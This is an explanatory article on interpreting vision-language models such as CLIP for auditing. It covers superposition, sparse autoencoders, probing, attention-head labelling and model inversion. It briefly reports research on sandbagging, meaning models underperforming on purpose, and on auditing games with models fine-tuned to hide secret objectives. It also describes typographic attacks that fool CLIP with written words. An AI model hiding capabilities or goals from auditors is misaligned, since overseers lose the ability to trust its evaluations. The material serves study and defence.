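# Interpreting internal features of vision-language models for auditing

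## What a vision-language model computes and what an audit looks for

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some VLMs score how well a picture matches a sentence; others take a picture and a question and write an answer. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) lists captioning personal photos, summarising news images, reading charts and inspecting medical scans among their uses.

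An audit of a vision-language model tries to establish what the model has learned, what it can do and where it fails. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only choose images and prompts and study the model's outputs. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer. For a given input, the activations at one layer form a vector, often with hundreds or thousands of entries, and interpretability research tries to work out what these vectors represent. How much this adds to ordinary testing depends on what the auditor hopes to find and on assumptions about how networks store information, which have not been fully confirmed.

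### From image to output

CLIP is the simpler of the two main designs. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It has two halves, an image encoder and a text encoder. In the versions that use a vision transformer, the image encoder cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the sequence through a stack of layers in which the patch vectors exchange information. One extra vector, the class token, goes through the layers with them and ends up representing the whole image. A final rescaling and a learned matrix turn the class token into an image vector $u$. The text encoder turns the caption into a vector $t$ of the same length, and CLIP's output is the cosine of the angle between the two:

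$$y = \frac{u \cdot t}{\|u\|\,\|t\|}$$

In training, CLIP receives a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs and computes this score for all $N \times N$ combinations. Training raises the scores of the $N$ true pairs and lowers the rest. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each step included more than a billion wrong pairs.

The trained model can be used as a classifier by encoding the name of each class as text and picking the name with the highest score. Used this way, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on. It had also learned to read text in pictures, guess where a photograph was taken and recognise actions. The training objective rewards whatever helps to match pictures with captions, so the model can learn abilities and shortcuts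 that nobody specified.

A generative VLM answers in words. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) credits LLaVA with standardising the usual pipeline, in which an image encoder feeds a small connecting network, which feeds a large language model. The InternVL and Qwen-VL families follow the same pipeline. The encoder is often CLIP or a close relative; LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses a CLIP vision transformer (*Counting Circuits*, 2026). Findings about CLIP's internals are therefore relevant to some generative models too, at least for the computation they share with CLIP.

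The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a recent example, in which an encoder of the SigLIP-2 type produces one vector per patch. A two-layer connector then compresses each two-by-two block of patches into a single vector, called a visual token, whose width matches the language model's input. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors in the preceding generation, Qwen2.5-VL, enter the language model's context like any other token embedding. The language model then produces its answer one token at a time, each conditioned on the image and all the text so far.

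An auditor therefore has several places to look, and each may hold different information. *From Pixels to Words* argues that encoders like CLIP and SigLIP keep the high-level meaning of a picture and discard texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure. The paper uses this claim to support a different design, so it is not a neutral source. If the claim is right, however, inspecting the language model cannot recover what the encoder discarded. The encoder can also hold information that never reaches the answer.

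Qwen3-VL uses a mechanism called DeepStack, which takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the activations of the language model's first three layers. An auditor who records only the visual tokens at the input therefore misses part of what the language model receives. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers nine models with three different implementations of this mechanism. The Qwen Team also trained the encoder further along with the rest of the model, on roughly a trillion tokens in the first joint stage alone, so a tool fitted to the published SigLIP-2 encoder may not work on the one inside the finished model.

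A few exceptions have no separate image encoder and feed projected image patches straight into the language model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) lists Fuyu, EVE, Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling among them. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) trained models with and without an encoder from scratch, using matched computing budgets. The encoder-free model did worse on visual understanding, even with a language model enlarged by the encoder's parameter count.

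### Features as directions

Auditing would be easiest if every neuron (a single entry of the activation vector) stood for one recognisable thing. Some neurons come close, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and an auditor learns little from labelling them.

Most current work looks for directions instead. A direction in activation space can run across many neurons at once, and how far an activation extends along it tracks how strongly some concept is present. A familiar precedent comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". The *linear representation hypothesis* generalises the idea. In the form given by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, it holds that the activation $h(x)$ for an input $x$ is approximately a weighted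 sum,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of concept $j$ and $\rho_j(x)$ measures how much of the concept the input has. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an illustration in which one activation lies far along the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid, peak and perhaps "Matterhorn", all at the same time.

There is decent evidence for this in language models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, cites work by Marks and Tegmark in which a simple linear classifier separated true statements from false ones across different topics. But *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in what they count as the same representation. Shi and colleagues also report that language models seem to arrange the days of the week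 and the months in a circle, which takes two dimensions. This may be a counterexample, though researchers dispute whether the circle is one feature or several compressed ones.

The word "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as human-understandable properties but hesitated, because a network might use a real regularity that people do not yet understand. Auditors have reason to share this concern, since surprising cues are often the ones worth finding.

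If concepts are directions, a layer can store more of them than it has neurons. A layer with 1,000 neurons has 1,000 dimensions, so it has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are *almost* perpendicular. Storing more features than dimensions in these overlapping directions is called *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze five artificial features into two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five in a pentagon.

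The price is interference. Suppose that every direction has length one and that someone reads feature $i$ by projecting the activation onto $w_i$. With $f_j$ for the true strength of feature $j$, the reading is

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

so every other active feature leaks in, in proportion to its overlap with $w_i$. When few features are active at once the leakage is usually small, which is why sparsity makes superposition workable.

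Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how far results from toy models carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, do not prove that feature directions overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each of two neurons responds to both features even though the directions are still perpendicular.

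### Sparse autoencoders

An auditor with a trained VLM has activations and does not know the directions. The most common tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to rebuild the activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries, an encoder computes $n$ feature activations, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$, and a decoder turns them back into an estimate of $x$:

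$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one sparse feature and gives its activation; the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

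The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the sizes of the feature activations, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. Without this penalty, or some other constraint that keeps $z$ sparse, there would be endless ways to rebuild $x$ from such a large set of directions, and most of them would be meaningless.

The penalty also pulls every activation towards zero, including those of features that are present. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a *top-k* SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest feature activations, sets the others to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone. The idea goes back to Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) and is now common in vision. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) trains top-k SAEs on the outputs of frozen image models, using further sparsity terms as well as the fixed $k$.

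Vision work also requires choosing which vectors to train on. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP's class token, one vector per image, with 30,000 features of which 64 could be active at once. CLIP computes its score from this vector, so the link from feature to output is short, but a feature on it cannot show where in the picture the concept is. Training on patches can show this, because each patch vector is tied to a location. A 224-pixel square image cut into 16-pixel patches gives 196 such vectors. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) trained on patches and recovered an image-level value by taking each feature's maximum over them. Patches are also useful for studying generative models, because the connector passes on patch vectors.

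No SAE rebuilds its input perfectly, and an error that looks small can have a large effect. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and substituted its reconstructions for the real activations. The SAE scored 98.2% on a common measure that compares the damage from this substitution with the damage from removing the activations altogether. Yet the resulting model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. The part that the SAE leaves out might contain what auditors are looking for.

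### A worked decomposition

A two-dimensional example shows what the sparsity penalty does. Take three feature directions, $v_1 = (1, 0)$ for "dog", $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ for "leash" and $v_3 = (0, 1)$ for "written word". A picture of a dog on a leash, with no writing in it, produces the activation

$$x = 2v_1 + 1v_2 = (2.6,\ 0.8)$$

Projecting $x$ onto each direction gives 2.6 for the dog, 2.2 for the leash and 0.8 for the written word, while the true values are 2, 1 and 0. The 0.8 is all interference from the leash, whose direction overlaps with $v_3$ by 0.8. An auditor who relied on projections would therefore report written text in a picture that has none.

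Requiring a good reconstruction does not fix this, because the code $2.6v_1 + 0.8v_3$ also equals $(2.6, 0.8)$ exactly, as do infinitely many mixtures of the two codes. Among these exact codes, the penalty favors the true one because its coefficients have the smallest sum, 3.0. The false code's coefficients sum to 3.4, and the sum for every mixture falls in between.

Shrinkage also occurs here. With $\lambda = 0.32$, the code that minimises the whole loss is $1.9v_1 + 0.9v_2$, which uses the right features but makes each a little too weak. A top-k SAE with $k = 2$ would not shrink them. But both exact codes use two features, so counting features would not distinguish them, and the choice would depend on the encoder the SAE had learned from other images.

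Now suppose the picture had shown a dog beside a written word, with strengths 2.6 and 0.8. The activation would be the same pair of numbers, so the penalty would again select dog and leash, this time wrongly. The selection relies on the assumption that the description with the lower penalty is the true one. This assumption is often reasonable, since most concepts are absent from most images.

The example also makes the task easier by supplying the directions. A real SAE has to learn them from the same activations, and Shi and colleagues stress that accurate reconstruction alone cannot show that it has found the right ones. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that even if a dictionary is sparse and accurate, and its directions are nearly perpendicular, its features may not match human concepts.

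### Probing, ablation and steering

An auditor who already has a concept in mind can look for it more directly with a *linear probe* than with an SAE. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on activations to predict a known label, such as whether the picture contains a leash. If the probe predicts well on new images, the information is in the activations and easy to extract.

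A successful probe is little evidence that the model uses the information. Shi and colleagues report that even randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing, make many properties of their inputs linearly readable. A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't read. In an example from their survey, a network stores two on-off features in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the other, a decoder with a ReLU recovers about 95% of the variance of each, while the best linear decoder recovers at most half.

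Finding out what the model uses requires intervening on it. *Ablation* sets a feature's activation to zero, or to some other fixed value, and lets the rest of the model run. Zeroing a sparse feature with activation $z_j$ and direction $d_j$ replaces $x$ with $x - z_j d_j$. If the output changes, the feature contributed to it. *Steering* raises or lowers the activation to change the output in a chosen way, for example by replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha d_j$. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) requires, in its definition of a concept direction, that adding a multiple of the direction makes the concept more probable.

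An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues recount, shows the difference between reading and using. Single neurons in language models detect French text. Ablating one of them raised the loss, the model's prediction error, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, a difference that detection alone would not have revealed.

However, an intervention can mislead if the decomposition behind it is wrong. In the dog-and-leash example, ablating the leash feature leaves $(2, 0)$, which is the dog feature at the correct strength. An auditor working from the false code would instead ablate the written-word feature, get $(2.6, 0)$, and might conclude from any change in the output that the model had been reading text.

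### What an audit may be looking for

Much of the work on CLIP is about finding harmful or spurious associations. An association is spurious when a cue predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. Dreyer and colleagues found that a skin-lesion classifier built on a CLIP model relied on features of the image background. An auditor who inspects internal features doesn't have to guess the cue beforehand, because a list of the features that drive a prediction may include one that is plainly irrelevant. Black-box tests can also find such cues, but only if someone thinks to vary them or varies many things at random. Once the auditor suspects a particular cue, a black-box test is usually the better way to check it, by editing the cue out of the image and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

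An audit may also look for capabilities that ordinary tests do not show. A low score shows only that the model did not perform well under the prompts tested. The prompts may have been poor, or the encoder may hold information that the language model fails to use. The model may also be underperforming on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies this behavior, which is called sandbagging. Probes seem well suited to finding hidden capabilities, but their evidence is indirect because the model may not be able to use the information a probe can read. To demonstrate a capability convincingly, auditors still need to get the model to perform the task, through a better prompt, steering or further training.

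For both targets, the auditor rarely knows whether the search has missed something. To address this, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it, which is called an *auditing game*. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual version, in which experimenters fine-tune a model to have a quirk that it hides, such as a secret objective or secret knowledge, and measure how much a given tool helps an auditor find it. Because the experimenters know the right answer, they can compare white-box with black-box methods in a way that audits of ordinary models don't allow.

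According to the same paper, its results may not generalize. The experimenters planted the quirks through narrow fine-tuning, and outcomes can vary considerably with how they did the training. It is also unclear whether a tool that helps with planted quirks helps as much with behaviour that arose on its own.

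## Reading single neurons, attention heads and directions in CLIP

Sparse autoencoders are now the usual way to look for features, but earlier studies of CLIP worked directly with its neurons, attention heads and the vectors its text encoder produces for words. Later tools have replaced many of these methods, but some of the findings have held up well, especially that a written word in a picture can override the rest of the picture.

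### Multimodal neurons

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP RN50x4, which is a convolutional network instead of a vision transformer. They relied mainly on two tools. *Feature visualization* repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an artificial image to maximize one neuron's activation. The other tool finds the real images in a dataset that activate the neuron most. Neither requires a hypothesis about the neuron beforehand, but a person still has to look at the images and name what they have in common.

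One CLIP neuron responded to photographs of spiders, an image of the word "spider" and Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. In 2005, neuroscientists had reported human neurons that responded to photographs, drawings and the written name of a particular actress. Goh and colleagues called the CLIP neurons *multimodal* because they also respond to one concept in several forms. These neurons are hard to visualise because optimising an image to activate one tends to mix the different kinds of image or show only one kind. The researchers therefore added a term to the optimisation that steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text.

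The researchers inspected 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic but had recognisable parts, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 6%. These figures depend on their own interpretation of the images. Multimodal neurons also occur outside CLIP. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes them in a language model that was trained only on text and later given image input. These neurons activate on specific image features and shift the model's next-word prediction towards related text.

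The images that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead an auditor about what it usually responds to. For a neuron associated with East Africa, Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images from across the range of activations, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and similar national symbols, so an auditor who looked only at those images would have concluded that the neuron was about geography. Medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity.

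Several neurons combined concepts in ways that would worry an auditor. In its summary of the study, OpenAI reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Similar associations appeared in the wider representation, beyond single neurons. When the researchers gave CLIP pictures of words and subtracted the average activation, the vector for "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the one for "Muslims", the highest for any other word that did not contain "terror".

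A neuron with a disturbing pair of triggers doesn't prove that the model makes biased decisions, and Goh and colleagues treat such neurons as warning signs. For emotions, they also traced which image neurons contribute to the score of a sentence such as "I feel confident". The neurons contributing to "confident" included one for overweight people, and those contributing to "pressured" included one for Asian culture. For each emotion they presented, they artificially raised the activation of the top contributing neuron on a blank image and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This is better evidence than a list of images that activate a neuron, but they tested only one neuron per emotion and used an unnatural input.

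The study also shows why a list of neurons is a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's researchers ran their own photographs through CLIP and noticed that it could often tell whether a picture was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. They found no San Francisco neuron, and the ability did not break down neatly into neurons for "California" and "city". OpenAI suggested that the information might lie along a direction or in some more complicated shape. Most of the people CLIP recognises also have no neuron of their own, and CLIP represents them through combinations of neurons.

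### Typographic attacks

Neurons that respond to both objects and words leave CLIP open to a *typographic attack*, in which someone adds written words to an image and the model misclassifies it. The mechanism is easiest to see in the score that CLIP gives to a caption. If one ignores where things are in the image, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* approximates this score as

$$\text{score} = \frac{x^\top W t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}$$

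where $x$ holds the activations of the neurons in the second-to-last layer, $t$ is the text vector and $W$ is a matrix that training has fixed. For a given caption, $Wt$ is simply a list of weights, one per neuron. A neuron with a large positive weight counts as evidence for the caption, whatever made it fire.

RN50x4 has a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the caption "poodle" has a weight of 1 on a dog neuron and the caption "piggy bank" has a weight of 1 on the finance neuron. A photograph of a poodle activates the dog neuron at 3 and the finance neuron at 0, so "poodle" scores higher. Drawing dollar signs over the photograph raises the finance neuron to 4, so "piggy bank" now scores higher, 4 to 3, even though the dog is just as visible.

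Goh and colleagues measured how often adding a written word to an image causes a CLIP-based classifier to mislabel it. They wrote a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet images and classified the results with a linear probe on CLIP's features. When the word was "trash", the probe classified 95.4% of the images as waste containers. It classified 62.2% as great white sharks with "shark", 46.5% as Siamese cats with "meow", and 36.4% as piggy banks with "$$$". Each attack changed less than 9% of the pixels. Handwritten labels on real objects often caused misclassifications too.

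The researchers found the words "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking through neurons for ones sensitive to text. They found "shark", "pizza" and "iPod" by trying short class names one after another, which requires only the model's outputs. An auditor could therefore have discovered the weakness without internal access, though a search through class names would not have tried "meow". Carrying out the attack doesn't require internal access either.

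The attack success rates do not show how much any one neuron contributes, because writing on an image changes many activations at once. To isolate the finance neuron's effect, an experiment would have to hold its activation fixed while leaving the dollar signs in the picture. Researchers have since suppressed text-sensitive features to defend against typographic attacks, and others have counted typographic failures in later CLIP models.

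Outside researchers reproduced the effect within the year. Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, wrote "bee" on a picture of an apple, and CLIP classified it as a bee with more than 98% confidence. Writing "beetle", which was not one of the available classes, also made CLIP answer "bee". A small "bike" on a picture of a Model T car lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, while a larger "mountain bike" did change it. On a crossword puzzle already full of words, the misleading label had to be bigger to change the answer. Noever and Noever tested single examples, so their results show that a label's size and surroundings can matter, but not how often they do.

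### Labelling attention heads with text

Auditors can use CLIP's text encoder to describe internal directions without looking at pictures one neuron at a time. Image and text vectors share a space, so an auditor can take the vector that a component of the image encoder writes into that space and find sentences whose vectors point the same way. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) did this for the attention heads of CLIP models built on vision transformers in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*.

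Each transformer layer has an attention part, in which several heads work in parallel to move information between patches, and an MLP, a small network that processes each patch vector separately. Both add their outputs to a running total. The final image vector $u$ is therefore a sum, apart from a rescaling step that the method handles separately:

$$u = u_0 + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} c_{l,h} + \sum_{l} m_l$$

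Here $c_{l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds directly to the image vector, $m_l$ is what the MLP in that layer adds, and $u_0$ comes from the starting value of the class token. The dot product distributes over this sum, so each head contributes $c_{l,h} \cdot t$ to a caption's score before division by the vectors' lengths.

Most of the terms mattered little. When the researchers replaced all the MLP terms with their averages over a dataset, a procedure called *mean-ablation*, the ImageNet accuracy of the large model ViT-L fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Averaging out all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, which left 64 heads to explain.

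For each head, they looked for a set of sentences $\mathcal{T}$ whose directions capture as much as possible of the variation in the head's output across images:

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\|\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - \bar{c})\big\|^2$$

Here $c_k$ is the head's output on image $k$, $\bar{c}$ is the average output over $K$ images, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part that lies in the span of the sentences' directions. An algorithm called TextSpan builds the set one sentence at a time. It starts with 3,498 candidate descriptions generated by ChatGPT and picks the one whose direction captures the most variation in the head's outputs. It then removes the component along that direction from the outputs and the remaining candidates, and repeats.

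Some heads had a clear theme. The top sentences for one were about shapes such as a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval; for another, they were about numbers of people or objects; for a third, they were about places such as the Arizona desert and Seoul. With 60 sentences per head, and everything outside these heads replaced by its average, the model still reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet. This shows that the chosen directions keep most of the information needed for classification, but it is weaker evidence that each sentence correctly describes its direction.

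A stronger test of the labels is to remove heads and check whether the labels predict the effect. The Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, and models tend to misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the heads whose labels described locations. In ViT-L, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%, with no further training. Ablating ten random heads also raised it, to 57.7% in the best of five trials, so part of the gain may not depend on the labels. The larger ViT-H improved much less, from 37.2% to 43.3%. The researchers already knew that the background was the problem, so the experiment supports using head labels to repair a known fault, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

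Splitting the same sum by patch shows which parts of an image contributed to the output. On one image, the patches showing the Eiffel Tower supplied most of a location head's output in the direction of the text "Photo taken in Paris, France". When used to map the main object in an image, patch contributions classified 75.21% of pixels correctly on a segmentation benchmark, compared with 70.27% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

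*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) later extended this labelling to several versions of CLIP. It used TextSpan to find sentences for each head, then had ChatGPT name the property those sentences share, giving it five hand-labelled heads as examples. It reports entanglement scores of 0.343 and 0.359 for two large models and between 0.437 and 0.541 for four smaller ones, which suggests that heads in larger models have more distinct roles. Many heads still have no obvious role. Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the head may have no coherent property, its property may be missing from the candidate sentences, or several heads may make sense only together.

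### Second-order effects of neurons

The decomposition into heads leaves out the neurons inside the MLPs, whose direct contribution to the image vector is close to constant. They still matter, because later attention heads pick up what they write and carry it to the class token. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, followed this route. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$ and image $I$, they define

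$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l' > l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i(I)\, a_i^{l',h}(I)\; P\,W^{l',h} w_n$$

The neuron's activation on patch $i$ is $p_i$, and $w_n$ is the direction it writes when active. A head $h$ in a later layer $l'$ gives that patch an attention weight $a_i^{l',h}$ and transforms the vector with its matrix $W^{l',h}$, and then $P$ maps the result into the shared image-text space. The sum runs over all later heads and patches, including the class token.

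When an auditor ablates a neuron, or switches it off, a small drop in performance doesn't prove that the neuron was unimportant. In ViT-B-32, a smaller CLIP model, averaging out the activations of every neuron in layer 9 left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3%. Removing only the neurons' second-order effects left it at 29.6%, even though these effects are just one of the routes by which the neurons act. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to *self-repair*, in which later parts of the network compensate for some of the loss when a component is removed.

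The second-order effects were also easier to describe. Each neuron had a significant effect on less than 2% of images, and the effect pointed in roughly the same direction every time, so that

$$\phi_n(I) \approx x_n(I)\, r_n + b_n, \qquad r_n \approx \sum_j \gamma_j\, t_j$$

with one fixed direction $r_n$ per neuron, a strength $x_n$ that varies with the image and a constant $b_n$. The second expression writes the neuron's direction as a weighted sum of a few text vectors $t_j$ from a large pool. With 128 descriptions per neuron, classification accuracy came close to the original.

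Many of the resulting descriptions list barely related things. One neuron's terms included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a yacht and a convertible car. These neurons seem much harder to interpret than those in RN50x4, where 76% were judged interpretable, but the two studies used different architectures, layers and criteria, so their results do not contradict each other. They suggest that studying hand-picked neurons from one layer makes CLIP look more interpretable than it is, which is one reason researchers moved on to learned features.

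The researchers tested whether these overlaps predict mistakes. They took neurons important for telling two classes apart, extracted words from their descriptions and had an image generator produce, for example, dogs surrounded by objects that the neurons associate with deer. On average, CLIP classified 22.7 out of 100 such pictures as deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For the other four class pairs, the average was between 5.3 and 8.0. Most of the pictures failed to fool CLIP, but the method beat every alternative on all five pairs, including one that chose the words closest to the difference between the two class names, so the descriptions do help predict CLIP's mistakes.

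### Writing an embedding as a sum of words

An auditor may want to describe the finished image vector and leave aside the component that produced each part. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, express it as a short list of words with positive weights. Their method solves

$$\min_{w \geq 0}\; \|Cw - z\|_2^2 + 2\lambda \|w\|_1$$

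where $z$ is the image vector, each column of $C$ is the vector of one word or phrase, and $w$ holds the weights. This is nearly the sparse autoencoder's loss, except that nobody trains the directions. They come from a fixed list of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in the captions of LAION-400M, a large public dataset of images and text. Weights cannot be negative, since it is hard to say what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean.

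CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of their common space, so the method first subtracts the average of each kind. It also assumes that concepts add up, which Bhalla and colleagues tested by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image. For ImageNet pictures, the best fit to the combined image's vector was 0.48 times the first picture's vector plus 0.45 times the second's, close to a plain average. But the cosine similarity between this fit and the actual vector was 0.76, which leaves about 42% of the vector's squared length unexplained, so concepts seem to add up only roughly.

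The resulting descriptions, usually of 5 to 20 terms, can reveal unlabelled features of a dataset. In CIFAR100, a standard set of small images, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the clothing concepts for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers then checked the images and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. They also used the word list to edit the representation. On photographs of celebrities, setting the weights for glasses to zero lowered the accuracy of detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender went from 97% to 96%. This edit acts on SpLiCE's version of the vector, so it is not direct evidence of how CLIP uses the original.

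### Turning captions back into images

Model inversion goes the other way, from a sentence to an image. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, start from random noise and adjust the pixels to solve

$$\max_x\; \cos\big(V(A(x)),\, T(p)\big) - R(x)$$

where $V$ and $T$ are the image and text encoders and $p$ is the prompt. $A$ applies random shifts, colour changes and noise, so that the picture has to match the prompt under many small alterations, and $R$ penalises images with too much pixel-to-pixel variation or very large pixel values. It is feature visualization with a caption in place of a neuron.

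A second CLIP model classified 98 of 100 inverted images for the prompt "A successful student in university" as showing a man. It classified 97 of 100 images for a mechanic as men, and all 100 images each for a nurse, a midwife and a kindergarten teacher as women. When the prompt specified a gender, the classification nearly always matched it, so the second model was probably not just sorting by profession. The counts may exaggerate the strength of the bias, because inversion optimises each image to match the prompt as closely as possible, and a slight preference for one gender could decide almost every run. Comparing CLIP's scores for real photographs of male and female mechanics would measure the preference more directly and would not require access to the model's internals.

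Other prompts brought up sexual content. With OpenAI's model, a safety filter flagged 94 of 100 images for one actress's name, compared with 7 to 22 for each of four male actors. The count for the actress was 43 with a model trained on the LAION-2B dataset and 53 with one trained on LAION-400M, which suggests that the training data is a cause. Even "A beautiful landscape" produced flagged images in three separate attempts. The words closest to that prompt in CLIP's space were harmless, such as "scenic" and "nature", while the words closest to the inverted image were offensive. Kazemi and colleagues caution that these associations may not appear when people use CLIP for its usual tasks of matching or classification.

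### Concepts missing from the vocabulary

TextSpan, the second-order descriptions and SpLiCE can only use terms from a predefined list. If an image vector contains a concept that is not on the list, the method either expresses it through nearby listed terms or leaves it in the error. Nearby terms are sometimes enough. For example, SpLiCE described the curly-coated retriever well with "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", without needing the breed's name. This worked less well for ImageNet classes such as "red-breasted merganser", and accuracy rose significantly once Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary. They knew which names were missing, but an auditor looking for an unexpected cue does not know which terms to add.

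SpLiCE's error term, the part of each CLIP embedding that its reconstruction misses, deserves more scrutiny than it gets. The reconstructions preserve much of the classification accuracy, but they often match the original vectors no better than reconstructions from random directions do. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the error to non-semantic noise. They may be largely right, but a benchmark can only detect lost information that its own classes depend on. A scanner artefact or watermark that no caption mentions would also end up in the error term.

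Choices about the word list can also hide a specific problem. SpLiCE removed captions marked as unsafe for work before counting words. This was a sensible precaution, but it probably makes the method worse at finding the sexual associations that inversion revealed.

Feature visualization needs no such list. One synthetic image for a South African neuron in RN50x4 contained the word "Imbewu", which Goh and colleagues did not recognize until they learned that it was the title of a South African television drama. But they admit that they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate how the model's three Africa neurons differ. Inspecting images this way also takes time for every neuron. A sparse autoencoder needs no list either, though someone still has to work out what each of its directions means.

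## Sparse features and the concepts that images and words share

Sparse autoencoders don't need predefined word lists, but this helps an auditor only if the learned features are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. In a vision-language model, it also matters whether one feature represents a concept in both images and text, because an auditor who finds a feature through text will want to know how it responds to images.

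### Measuring monosemanticity

Goh and colleagues judged CLIP's neurons by looking at the images that activated them. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, which is too many to inspect this way. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes an automatic measure, the *monosemanticity score*. The score is based on the idea that if a unit responds to one concept, the images that activate it should resemble each other.

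The calculation uses a large set of images that the SAE has not seen. A separate image encoder turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images $n$ and $m$. The unit's activations are rescaled so that the lowest in the set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which gives a value $a_n$ for each image. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two activations:

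$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which is almost certainly a slip. With that formula, a feature that fired at full strength on 50 of 50,000 images could score at most about 0.000001, yet the paper reports features that score 1.00.

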